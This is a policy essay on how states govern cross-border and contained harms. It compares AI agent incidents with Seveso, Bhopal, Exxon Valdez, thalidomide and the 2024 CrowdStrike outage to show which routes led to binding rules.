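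A victim state can use market access most directly when the harm comes from a product sold there. An agent that attacks an Australian server may belong to a company with no Australian customers, or run on a model that the company doesn't sell. Australia could still threaten to restrict the company's other products, but restricting them would be a sanction and would also hurt Australian users.

States can also withhold approval for data centres, which AI companies need in places with spare land and electricity. As a condition of approval, a host government could require a company to keep records of what its agents do and report intrusions promptly. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their use of land and energy, then made efficiency a condition of new permits. But companies can respond by building elsewhere, and much of the building moved across the border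 to Johor, in Malaysia. A host also takes on some responsibility, because it may become the source state for agents that run on its territory.

Procurement, the government's own buying, is faster than either because it usually needs no new law. Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, days after the company became widely known. A government could also write duties into its contracts, such as reporting an intrusion within days and keeping the logs, though these would bind only companies that want the contract.

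A few states control something that AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which in principle gives the Netherlands far more leverage over AI than it had over Alsatian salt. The Netherlands has restricted exports of these machines to China, largely at the urging of the United States. It has not used this leverage to demand safeguards from American developers, and it would find that hard to do while it depends on the United States for its defence.

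### What source states can answer with

A source state can threaten to restrict trade that matters more to the victim than the AI rule does. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on access to American chips for any country with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. The Canadian dispute was about revenue rather than safety, but a government planning to restrict an American AI product would have to expect similar pressure.

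Companies can also withdraw or withhold a service. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release a new model in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. This threat is sometimes weaker than it looks. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, but it restored access within about a month, after making changes the authority had asked for. But a company has much less to lose by leaving a small, poor country than by leaving Italy. Openly available models also weaken the threat, because users can keep running copies they already have.

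A source state can block an agreement by objecting in a body that decides by consensus, as any participating government can in the talks on autonomous weapons held in Geneva since 2014. Exposed states can move a subject to a body that votes. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition. But the panel only gives advice, and a treaty limiting American developers would be of little use unless the United States joined it.

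### Why the division is too simple

Governments' stated positions on AI in 2025 and 2026 only partly fit the pusher and dragger model. Under that model, the United States and China would resist strict rules because their own companies would bear most of the cost. States without major developers would push for strict rules because they would be exposed to the harm and have little to give up.

The United States often behaved as the model predicts. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, a White House adviser rejected global governance of AI altogether, but the United States did endorse that summit's voluntary declaration.

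China signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, warning that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Under the model, a leading developer should be less keen on such a body. But supporting one doesn't amount to accepting burdensome limits, and China's proposal put more weight on sharing the technology than on limiting it. China also had good reason to object to US restrictions on chip exports.

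Britain also declined to sign in Paris, but for different reasons from America's. It said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A count of signatures would group Britain with the United States, although Britain was asking for more detail.

Many exposed states are also customers of the source states, and strict rules could lose them AI services and investment. At the time of the Paris summit, France announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the US government treated this demand as an advantage and called for selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Because they have this much to lose, some states that look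 like pushers are closer to intermediates.

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. He was asking for greater independence as well as protection from harm. A joint project to build models or data centres could increase these countries' independence without a safety treaty, but it would also make them source states.

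A country can also become a source state without developing a frontier model. If a Brazilian company uses its own computers to run an agent built on an openly available Chinese model, and the agent breaks into a server in Chile, Brazil is the source state and Chile is the victim state. China may matter for preventing a repeat because the model's developer is based there, but Chile would first ask Brazil to act.

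The United States and China are victims as well as sources. An American company's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so American regulators have reason to control such failures even without foreign pressure. Each country also has networks that the other's agents could enter, which makes reciprocal limits possible, and the two announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Each government could agree to keep its agents out of the other's power grid and hospitals, and enforce the promise by threatening to respond in kind. Such a bargain could exclude every other country, including Australia.

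## Why did the contained disasters at Seveso and Bhopal lead to international rules?

States negotiated over smelter fumes and Rhine salt because the damage had crossed a border. The poison clouds at Seveso in Italy in 1976 and Bhopal in India in 1984 each stayed inside one country. European governments still adopted a binding directive in response to Seveso, and Bhopal helped bring about a treaty open to every member of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions.

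### Dioxin at Seveso

On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at the ICMESA chemical plant, north of Milan, stopped a batch of trichlorophenol before it was finished, because Italian law required the plant to close for the weekend. They shut off the reactor's steam heating and stirrer. With the rest of the site winding down, the steam had become much hotter than usual, but the operators had no instrument showing its temperature. The hot upper wall of the reactor warmed the unstirred liquid next to it and started a slow reaction. About seven hours later the reaction ran out of control, and a safety valve opened.

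The process normally produced only traces of TCDD, the most toxic dioxin. That day the plant released up to 30 kilograms of it, according to *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*. The most contaminated zone had 736 residents, the next had 4,737, and a large outer zone had 31,800. The company took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin, and evacuation began only after 15 days.

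The Seveso accident killed no one immediately. The clearest injury was chloracne, a severe skin disease that about 200 children developed and later recovered from, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. Evidence on cancer is less clear. In *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"*, Pesatori, Consonni and colleagues (2009) found no more cancers overall than expected in any zone between 1977 and 1996. *TCDD and cancer* reports 42 cancer deaths in the most contaminated zone by 2001, against 40.8 expected. However, *Dioxin Revisited* reports that lung cancer deaths among men in the two most contaminated zones were about 30 percent above expectation over twenty years, though so few people had high exposure that the true increase could be anywhere from nothing to 70 percent.

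The reactor, its operators and everyone it poisoned were in Italy. A defender of the containment claim could still call Switzerland a source state, because ICMESA's owner, Givaudan, and Givaudan's owner, Hoffmann-La Roche, were both Swiss. But the Community was not regulating a foreign polluter, since the directive that followed did not apply in Switzerland, which was outside the European Community, the forerunner of the EU.

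### A directive for the common market

The Commission of the European Communities, the Community's executive, wrote in its *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) that debates in the European Parliament and among ministers after Seveso had led it to propose a law. This is unusually direct evidence of what caused a rule. The Commission also listed other accidents, including the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. The Netherlands had passed a law on major accidents in 1977, and Britain and Italy were preparing their own rules. Seveso therefore sped up a change that had already begun in some countries. It caused no immediate deaths, so severity alone does not explain its influence.

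Each country could have kept its own rules, but the Commission objected that uneven safety rules distorted competition by affecting product prices and companies' choice of where to invest, a problem known as regulatory arbitrage. The argument also gave the Community a legal basis to act, because it had no general power over the environment until 1987 but could align national laws that affected the common market. According to *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (Farmer, 2012), later versions of the directive rest on the environmental power. The economic argument may have been partly a way for governments to pass a safety law they already wanted.

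The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) required a unanimous vote. Its main duties were:

- Manufacturers must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to inspectors that they have done so.
- A manufacturer that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances must report to the authorities on its plant, the accidents that could happen there and its emergency plans.
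- The authorities must have an emergency plan for the area outside the plant, and people who live nearby must learn what to do in an accident.
- Governments must report major accidents to the Commission, which keeps a register from which all members can learn.

The directive gave existing plants until January 1985 to comply and until July 1989 to supply full reports. Governments could adopt stricter rules. If an accident might also affect another member state, they had to give that state the safety information they gave their own residents. Although the directive was binding, Italy itself did not put it into national law until 1988.

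The Community extended the directive in 1987 and 1988, partly in response to the Sandoz warehouse fire in Switzerland and the Bhopal disaster in India, whose gas could never have reached Europe. It replaced the directive in 1996 with Seveso II, which became mandatory for industry in February 1999, according to Porter's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*. Seveso III followed in 2012 and covers more than 12,000 establishments. *The Seveso Directive* (2019), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, lists Bhopal among the accidents behind these revisions, along with explosions at Enschede in the Netherlands and Toulouse in France.

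Seveso refutes the strict claim that contained harms lead only to national law. The cause and damage were both in Italy, yet the European Commission said the disaster had prompted its proposal for a directive. That directive bound ten states in 1982, nine of which had not been harmed by the cloud from the ICMESA plant, so it is hard to save the claim by treating Community law as domestic law.

### The missing drums

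Waste from the clean-up did cross a border. In September 1982, a contractor took 41 drums of contaminated material out of the ICMESA plant after insisting that Givaudan should not know where they were going. Swiss television journalists traced the drums to Saint-Quentin in northern France in February 1983 but lost the trail there. That May, the drums turned up in a disused slaughterhouse in a French village. Roche took charge of them and had the waste burned in Switzerland in 1985.

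The drums had exposed people in France to a danger that their government did not know about. In December 1984, the Community adopted a directive requiring companies to notify the authorities before moving hazardous waste across a border. Officials were already preparing such a law when journalists broke the story, so the scandal probably helped the directive pass rather than inspired it.

The link to the Basel Convention of 1989, the global treaty on hazardous waste shipments, is weaker. Under the convention, which more than 190 parties have joined, an exporting state must obtain written consent from the importing state and from any state the waste passes through. This rule would have exposed the secret journey of the Seveso drums. But most of the pressure for a global treaty came from waste that companies in rich countries sent to poor ones. In 1988, for example, Nigerians found thousands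 of drums of Italian toxic waste in the port of Koko. Koko didn't start the negotiations either, because governments had authorised them in 1987 after a proposal from Switzerland and Hungary.

This sequence fits the spillover claim fairly well, although the danger that crossed the border in 1982 caused no damage, as far as anyone knows. It should be counted separately from the cloud, which led to a different law for different reasons.

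### Bhopal and the American parent company

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank and drove gas out over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. The tank's refrigeration system was off, and other safety equipment was out of service or too weak to cope. Union Carbide, the American parent company, has blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blame poor maintenance and cost-cutting.

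Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal differ mainly in the period covered and the proof required. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that between 7,000 and 10,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. According to Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy among world’s major industrial accidents in a century*, an ILO report cites government figures of 15,000 deaths over the years and says that at least 30 tons of gas escaped, affecting more than 600,000 people. Even by the lowest count, Bhopal was far deadlier than Seveso.

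Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the Indian company that ran the Bhopal plant. American lawyers sued the parent in the United States within days of the disaster. In March 1985, India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims. The government then sued in New York, arguing that the parent was responsible for the plant and that Indian courts were not equipped for such a case. In May 1986, the American judge, John Keenan, ruled that the case belonged in India, where most of the witnesses and records were, provided that Union Carbide accepted the authority of Indian courts.

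India claimed about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, and in 2023 it refused a government request to reopen the case for more money. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to India after the disaster, and police there arrested him and released him on bail. He left the country and never returned to face trial.

The litigation led to compensation but no international rule on when a parent company is liable for a foreign subsidiary. United Nations talks on a code of conduct for multinational companies began in the 1970s and collapsed in 1992.

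### National laws, a handbook and a treaty

India passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986, which gave the national government broad powers over hazardous industry. India also tightened its factory law in 1987 and required hazardous plants to carry public liability insurance from 1991.

The United States changed its law too. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of other chemicals sent more than a hundred people to hospital in August 1985. The next year, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required companies to disclose the hazardous chemicals they held and communities to plan for accidents. The disaster in India had helped bring about a national law in another country without any agreement between the two governments, an outcome the popular claim doesn't account for.

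In 1988 the UN Environment Programme launched APELL (Awareness and Preparedness for Emergencies at Local Level). Its handbook sets out ten steps for officials, companies and residents to identify local hazards, combine their emergency plans and rehearse them. The programme was voluntary for governments and companies. The chemical industry helped develop it, and it drew on an American industry scheme.

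The ILO went further, with a treaty. Its conference passed a resolution on hazardous industrial processes in June 1985, six months after Bhopal, and it published a code of practice in 1991. Governments, employers and workers then agreed the *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993). Its preamble mentions the code but no particular accident, so the evidence that Bhopal caused the treaty is less direct than the Commission's statement about Seveso.

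Much of Convention 174 resembles the Seveso directive: employers must identify hazardous plants, report on their safety and prepare for emergencies. Authorities must keep new plants at a suitable distance from homes and may suspend any operation that poses an imminent threat. Workers who reasonably believe that a major accident is about to happen may stop the work without being punished. These rules apply whether or not an accident could affect another country.

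Under one article on multinational business, a state that bans a substance, technology or process because it could cause a major accident must tell any importing country about the ban and the reasons for it. That duty would not have helped Bhopal, because methyl isocyanate was legal in the United States. The article also does not stop a company from building a less safe version of a permitted plant abroad.

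Only about a tenth of the ILO's 187 members have ratified the 1993 convention. The dated list in *Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents Convention, 1993* has 19 ratifications, including Switzerland's in April 2022. It is probably more accurate than a September 2023 slide by Graczyk, in *The ILO and chemical safety in the world of work*, which gave 18. India ratified in 2008, 24 years after Bhopal. The United States and Italy are not on the list. A contained disaster can lead to a treaty, but this treaty binds few of the countries where the next accident might happen.

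### The Sandoz fire

On 1 November 1986, a fire broke out in a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, Switzerland. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine, turned it red and killed fish downstream in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The countries along the river had an alarm system, but nobody activated it for almost a day, according to UN Today (2026).

In 1992, members of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a treaty on industrial accidents that could harm other countries. According to EECentre, a UN site on environmental emergencies, they negotiated it in response to the Sandoz fire. A UNECE presentation, reproduced in Capacity4dev's *Convention On The Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents (Helsinki, 1992)*, gives both Seveso and Sandoz as background. Sandoz better explains the treaty's scope. The preamble to UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary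 Effects of Industrial Accidents* (1992) refers to cross-border effects, and the treaty does not cover an accident that could harm only the country where it happens.

The Seveso directive did influence how some members apply the treaty. In declarations listed by InforMEA, the Netherlands reserved the right to use the directive's threshold quantities instead of the treaty's, and France said it would apply the treaty in accordance with the directive. These governments had already accepted most of the necessary duties for accidents at home.

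This also makes it hard to compare the two treaties. UNECE's treaty, which followed cross-border damage, took effect in 2000 and has 43 parties, most of the countries in its region, though two countries that signed it in 1992 have still not ratified it. Convention 174 has 19 parties from the whole world. EU members could join UNECE's treaty with little extra work, whereas many of the ILO's members would have had to create an inspection system from scratch, so the difference in membership supports the spillover claim less than it seems to.

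### How one country's law became a shipping rule

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. An American ship had polluted American waters. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers using American ports to have double hulls, with a gap between the outer hull and the tanks so that a moderate collision or grounding would not release the oil. The law also set dates for phasing out single-hull ships, and it applied to foreign ships as well as American ones.

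The United States then took its proposal to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. In March 1992, governments amended MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, to require double hulls or an approved alternative on large new tankers everywhere. The amendment took effect in July 1993, four years after the spill. Under MARPOL's procedure, such an amendment takes effect on a fixed date without each parliament having to ratify it, unless a third of the members, or members with half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

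Other governments had good reason not to object. Many shipowners wanted to keep trading with the United States and would have ordered double hulls anyway, and a worldwide rule put the same cost on their competitors. Single-hulled ships shut out of American ports could also move to other countries' waters. European governments worried about this after the tanker *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, and they pressed for a faster phase-out of these ships.

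The United States did not accept the double-hull amendment because it objected to the alternative designs. A state can therefore use its market to push other states to accept a binding rule while keeping its own stricter law.

### Which routes produced binding rules

These cases show five ways in which a contained disaster can affect rules elsewhere.

| Route | Case | Result | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
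| A common market | Seveso | The 1982 directive and its successors | Strong: all members must comply, and the Commission can take them to court |
| Multinational ownership | Bhopal | A settlement with the parent company | None on states |
| The same technology in many countries | Bhopal and Institute | The American law of 1986 and APELL | Strong inside the United States; none from APELL |
| An existing body with a mandate | Bhopal | ILO Convention 174 | Full, but only for the 19 states that ratified |
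| Access to a large market | *Exxon Valdez* | Double hulls under MARPOL | Strong for nearly all large new tankers |

The two strongest results came where states already had a way to make binding law and where those who stayed out stood to lose trade. Once the directive was law, a Community member could not refuse it and stay in the common market, and a shipowner without double hulls risked losing American business. The ILO also had a way to make law, but a state that ignores Convention 174 loses nothing. Foreign ownership and shared technology gave other countries a reason to take an interest, but didn't oblige them to act.

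These routes often work together. Shared technology made Bhopal relevant to the ILO's members, and the American double-hull law would have had less effect abroad without the International Maritime Organization. The table is therefore a rough guide to what each route contributed. The five cases were chosen because they led to rules, so they cannot show how often contained disasters lead to none.

### Which routes exist for AI

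Of the five, the common market is the most ready to be used for AI. The AI Act rests largely on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, the modern form of the power behind the 1982 Seveso directive. If an AI system in an Italian hospital gave patients the wrong doses, the Commission could propose stricter rules for all 27 members even if nobody outside Italy had been harmed. The Seveso directive needed every government's agreement, but a qualified majority of governments can now pass such a law together with the European Parliament, under a system that no other region has a comparable version of.

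Multinational ownership is common in AI, but Bhopal suggests that it is a poor route to new rules. If an American company's model harmed a patient in India, the patient might sue in the United States, only for the court to send the case back to India, as happened to the Indian government in 1986. The information duty in Convention 174 would be easier to apply to AI. A government that banned a type of AI system as unsafe might have to tell every country that imports it. But such a duty would again not cover systems that are legal where companies make them and dangerous where people use them.

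Shared technology is even more common in AI than in chemicals, since many countries can use the same model. After an accident in one country, regulators in the others have an obvious reason to check their own users, as Americans checked the plant at Institute after Bhopal. They can do so under national law, without a treaty.

AI has no general counterpart to the ILO or the International Maritime Organization, but existing bodies can deal with AI in their own fields. The ILO's members agreed in 2025 that a planned convention on platform work, such as ride-hailing and delivery, should cover automated decisions about workers. This route is slow. In 2017, experts recommended that the ILO merge its older rules on chemicals (Graczyk, 2026, *Chemicals and the World of Work*). Its governing body didn't put the subject on the conference agenda until March 2024, and the first of two required discussions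 is due in June 2027, by which time AI models could have gone through several generations.

If the United States or the EU made market access depend on a safety condition, companies might apply it worldwide to avoid maintaining separate versions. But software is easier to vary by country than a tanker's hull, so a developer could keep the safeguard on for European users and switch it off for others. Making the condition a worldwide rule would require something like MARPOL, a treaty that most states have already joined and can amend without negotiating a new one. The Council of Europe's AI convention has far fewer members and no comparable set of technical standards to amend.

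## Who makes the rules when one product fails in many countries at once?

After Bhopal, Americans worried about a plant of their own that handled the same chemical. In a common-mode harm, by contrast, the damage itself occurs in many countries. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide injured unborn children in dozens of countries. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Neither event led to a treaty. Governments wrote most of the new rules after thalidomide, and companies wrote most of those that followed the outage.

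### A sedative for pregnant women

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it reached 46 countries and became one of the world's best-selling drugs. Its makers had little evidence for their claims of safety. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* explains that routine tests on rodents had found nothing toxic, so nobody expected the harm it did in humans. Taken in early pregnancy, thalidomide could stop a child's arms and legs from forming and damage the ears, eyes and heart. Common estimates exceed 10,000 affected children, but nobody knows the true number, and the number of miscarriages is even less certain.

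Doctors noticed a different side effect first. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a short letter to the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, whose patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years. They had tingling in their feet and then their hands, and the symptoms faded after they stopped taking it.

That letter helped to protect the United States. In September 1960 an American company had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* credits her doubts about the drug's safety in pregnancy, while *Thalidomide-Revisited* credits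 the reports of nerve damage. Both explanations can be true, because Kelsey reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus, and she asked the company for proof that thalidomide did not.

The application was still pending when West Germany withdrew the drug. But the American company had already given doctors more than two million tablets for loosely supervised trials. Seventeen affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. Britain and West Germany had no official with Kelsey's power to keep a new drug off the market until its maker showed it was safe.

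### How the warning spread

In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told a medical meeting that he suspected thalidomide of causing malformations in babies. A newspaper reported this eight days later, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug almost at once. In Australia, William McBride had independently reached the same conclusion. He wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5 percent of babies normally had serious malformations, compared with almost 20 percent when the mother had taken thalidomide.

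The British distributor stopped sales within days of the German withdrawal. But Canadian pharmacies could sell the drug until March 1962, and its main Japanese seller did not recall it until that September, ten months after West Germans had learned of the danger. No government had a duty to warn the others. News of the danger spread through newspapers, medical journals and the companies, which had reasons to play it down. The drug was sold as Contergan in West Germany and as Distaval in Britain and Australia, so a doctor who read about one might not realise that a patient was taking the other.

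### National laws and a European directive

American law changed first, although most of the victims lived elsewhere. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but the bill was mainly about prices and close to failing. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a version of the bill unanimously. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it. Companies had to report adverse reactions and obtain consent from people in trials. They also had to prove that a drug worked, a requirement that would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It came from Kefauver's older complaints about the industry, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass it.

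In 1963 Britain set up a committee to review new drugs, and companies voluntarily agreed to wait for its approval. From 1964 doctors sent the committee yellow cards reporting suspected drug reactions. A 1968 act, in force from 1971, made licences compulsory. West Germany had passed its first general medicines law a few months before the scandal broke, but it only required companies to register their drugs. A 1964 amendment required evidence of testing, but companies did not have to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until a 1976 act took effect in 1978. The country with the most victims therefore took about 15 years to adopt a rule that the United States had adopted in one year.

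In January 1965 the European Economic Community adopted a directive that obliged its six members to require authorisation before a medicine went on sale. They had to refuse authorisation if the medicine was harmful or its maker had not shown that it worked. The preamble calls public health the primary purpose but says that the rules should not hinder trade or the pharmaceutical industry. It doesn't mention thalidomide. The directive's timing and content make a connection very likely, but the Community also had a separate reason to act, because six different licensing systems would have obstructed the common market. It gave similar reasons for the Seveso directive in 1982.

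### Sharing reports of side effects

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet each year as the World Health Assembly. In 1963, according to *A Qualitative Study of Stakeholders' Views on Pharmacovigilance System, Policy, and Coordination*, the Assembly adopted a resolution on spreading information about adverse drug reactions quickly. It asked governments to tell the WHO at once if they banned or restricted a drug because of serious side effects. In 1968 ten countries that already collected reports of adverse reactions began pooling them in a WHO programme. *WHODrug* traces the programme to the thalidomide disaster. It had 165 members by 2019. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has supported the programme since 1978 and manages its database, which holds more than 28 million reports.

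Pooling reports helps because a rare reaction can look like chance in a single country. If a drug injures one user in 10,000, a country with 20,000 users can expect two cases, while twenty such countries together can expect forty. The members send their reports to the database, and the centre looks for *signals*, the WHO's term for early evidence of a possible safety problem. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a signal as a concern or hypothesis rather than a finding.

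To find signals, the centre compares *O*, the number of reports that name both a drug and a reaction, with *E*, the number it would expect if the two were unrelated:

*E* = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) ÷ all reports

*IC* = log₂[(*O* + ½) ÷ (*E* + ½)]

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 mention a drug and 500 mention limb defects. Then *E*, the number of reports expected to mention both by chance, is 1. If 20 reports mention both, the information component (*IC*) is about 3.8, far above 0, which would mean no excess. Experts then read the individual reports, because a frightening news story can also increase reporting. The centre warns national regulators, which decide whether to act.

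In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States began writing common technical guidelines for testing drugs, and they later added a common format for applications. The guidelines bind companies only where a national or regional regulator adopts them. Companies' wish to avoid repeating the same tests in three markets explains this agreement better than thalidomide does, since the agreement came three decades after the disaster. Thalidomide does explain why regulators wanted tests in pregnant animals at all.

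### Was there a treaty?

States adopted no treaty on testing drugs or reporting side effects. The Erice Declaration of 1997, on communicating drug safety information, binds no state. Health professionals and others drew it up at a meeting in Sicily, although *Pharmacovigilance*, a survey of drug monitoring, describes it as an international agreement that all WHO members eventually signed. Several European countries did sign a convention in 1964 to create a common pharmacopoeia, a book of standards for the ingredients of medicines. But that treaty deals with purity, and thalidomide injured children even when it was pure.

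Governments could have made binding rules without negotiating a new treaty. The WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on the safety of medicines in international trade, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. The Assembly has used this power for infectious diseases but never for drug safety. The lack of a suitable body therefore can't explain why there is no treaty.

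A better explanation is that national licensing provided most of the protection. A country that refuses to license a drug protects its own patients even if all its neighbours allow it. It pays for the review and receives most of the benefit, like the state that spends 10 on a safeguard and saves itself 12. Sharing reports helps other countries, but it costs little for a government that already collects them, and members receive everyone else's reports in return.

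For narcotics, however, states adopted a treaty. Agreed in March 1961, eight months before the thalidomide warnings, it limits the production and trade of drugs such as heroin. Smugglers ignore licences, so lax controls in one country can undermine strict controls in another. Grünenthal and its partners sold thalidomide through doctors and pharmacies, and a regulator could stop nearly all of those sales.

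National licensing works less well in a country that cannot enforce it. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* recounts that a few years after thalidomide was withdrawn, a doctor found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy. The drug came back into use in Brazil, where leprosy was common, and doctors have since documented more than thirty affected births in South America, most of them Brazilian. The danger was known everywhere by then, but Brazil lacked control over who received the tablets. A treaty would have helped patients only if it had brought money or inspectors.

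### A missing value in a security update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software checks computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything the computer does. An error in the kernel can stop the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

The company sends out new versions of the program itself, and also small files that tell the program which suspicious behaviour to look for. One of those files triggered the crash, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains:

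1. In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests missed the mismatch. They used a "wildcard" for the 21st item, which accepts anything, so the program never tried to read it.
3. The first file went out on 5 March and three more followed in April. All of them used the wildcard, and nothing went wrong.
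4. On 19 July a new file told the program to look for something specific in the 21st item. The software that checked the file approved it, because it also assumed that there would be 21.
5. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its list into memory it had no right to use, and crashed Windows.

The file went out at 04:09 UTC, early afternoon in eastern Australia and just after midnight in New York. CrowdStrike replaced it 78 minutes later, but the outage lasted longer because, as Tokar (2026) points out in *The 21st Field*, withdrawing the file did nothing for machines that had already crashed. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so an affected machine often crashed again before it could download the correction. Someone then had to start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need a long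 recovery key, which some organisations had stored on computers that had also crashed.

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. A week later, the number of Windows machines connected to its service was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about one percent from week to week.

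No reliable figure exists for the worldwide cost of the outage. The most common estimate, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, so it leaves out foreign and small firms. Parametrix put health care losses at $1.94 billion and airline losses at $0.86 billion. Delta alone claims to have lost about $500 million, which would be well over half of the airline total. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion. The risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, as CIO Dive reported. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it gains if companies believe they are underinsured, but Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage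 to be uninsured.

### Lawsuits and new engineering rules

In September 2024 a CrowdStrike executive, Adam Meyers, apologised to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. (ITPro wrongly names the chief executive, George Kurtz, as the witness.) The hearing produced no federal law on software updates, and most of the argument about responsibility moved to American courts.

Shareholders accused CrowdStrike of hiding poor testing. A federal judge dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, but he allowed them to try again (Reuters, *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage*, 2026). He had already rejected a claim by stranded airline passengers because he found it barred by the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that overrides state rules on airline services (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike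 outage*). An appeals panel also ruled against the passengers, and in September 2026 one of them asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026). The airline law may therefore protect a software company from claims by people it never dealt with.

Delta has done better, since a Georgia judge let most of its case against CrowdStrike proceed in May 2025. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reported that the two companies' suits against each other were still pending in June 2026, when the US government closed its inquiry into how Delta had treated passengers. The next month, United Airlines sued an insurer over a $5 million share of its losses, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). These cases may settle who pays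 in the United States, but they don't bind courts in Australia or Germany.

CrowdStrike changed its own practices much sooner. Within a week it had written a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its list. It began testing every new file inside the program that would use it and releasing files to progressively larger groups of machines. It also let customers control when they receive the files and hired two outside firms to review its code.

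In 2025 Microsoft introduced a tool that lets computers download a repair when they cannot start, and gave security companies an early version of a system for running their products outside the kernel. From April that year, it also required members of its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems. This requirement is probably the broadest rule to come out of the outage. Although no parliament voted on it, it applies to security companies in many countries because they need Microsoft's cooperation.

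### Laws that predated the outage

Several laws on critical technology suppliers took effect soon after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 but were not responses to it. The EU adopted its Digital Operational Resilience Act in December 2022, although the act has applied only since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to manage the risk of technology failures and puts their most important suppliers under direct European supervision. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European arms of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but not CrowdStrike.

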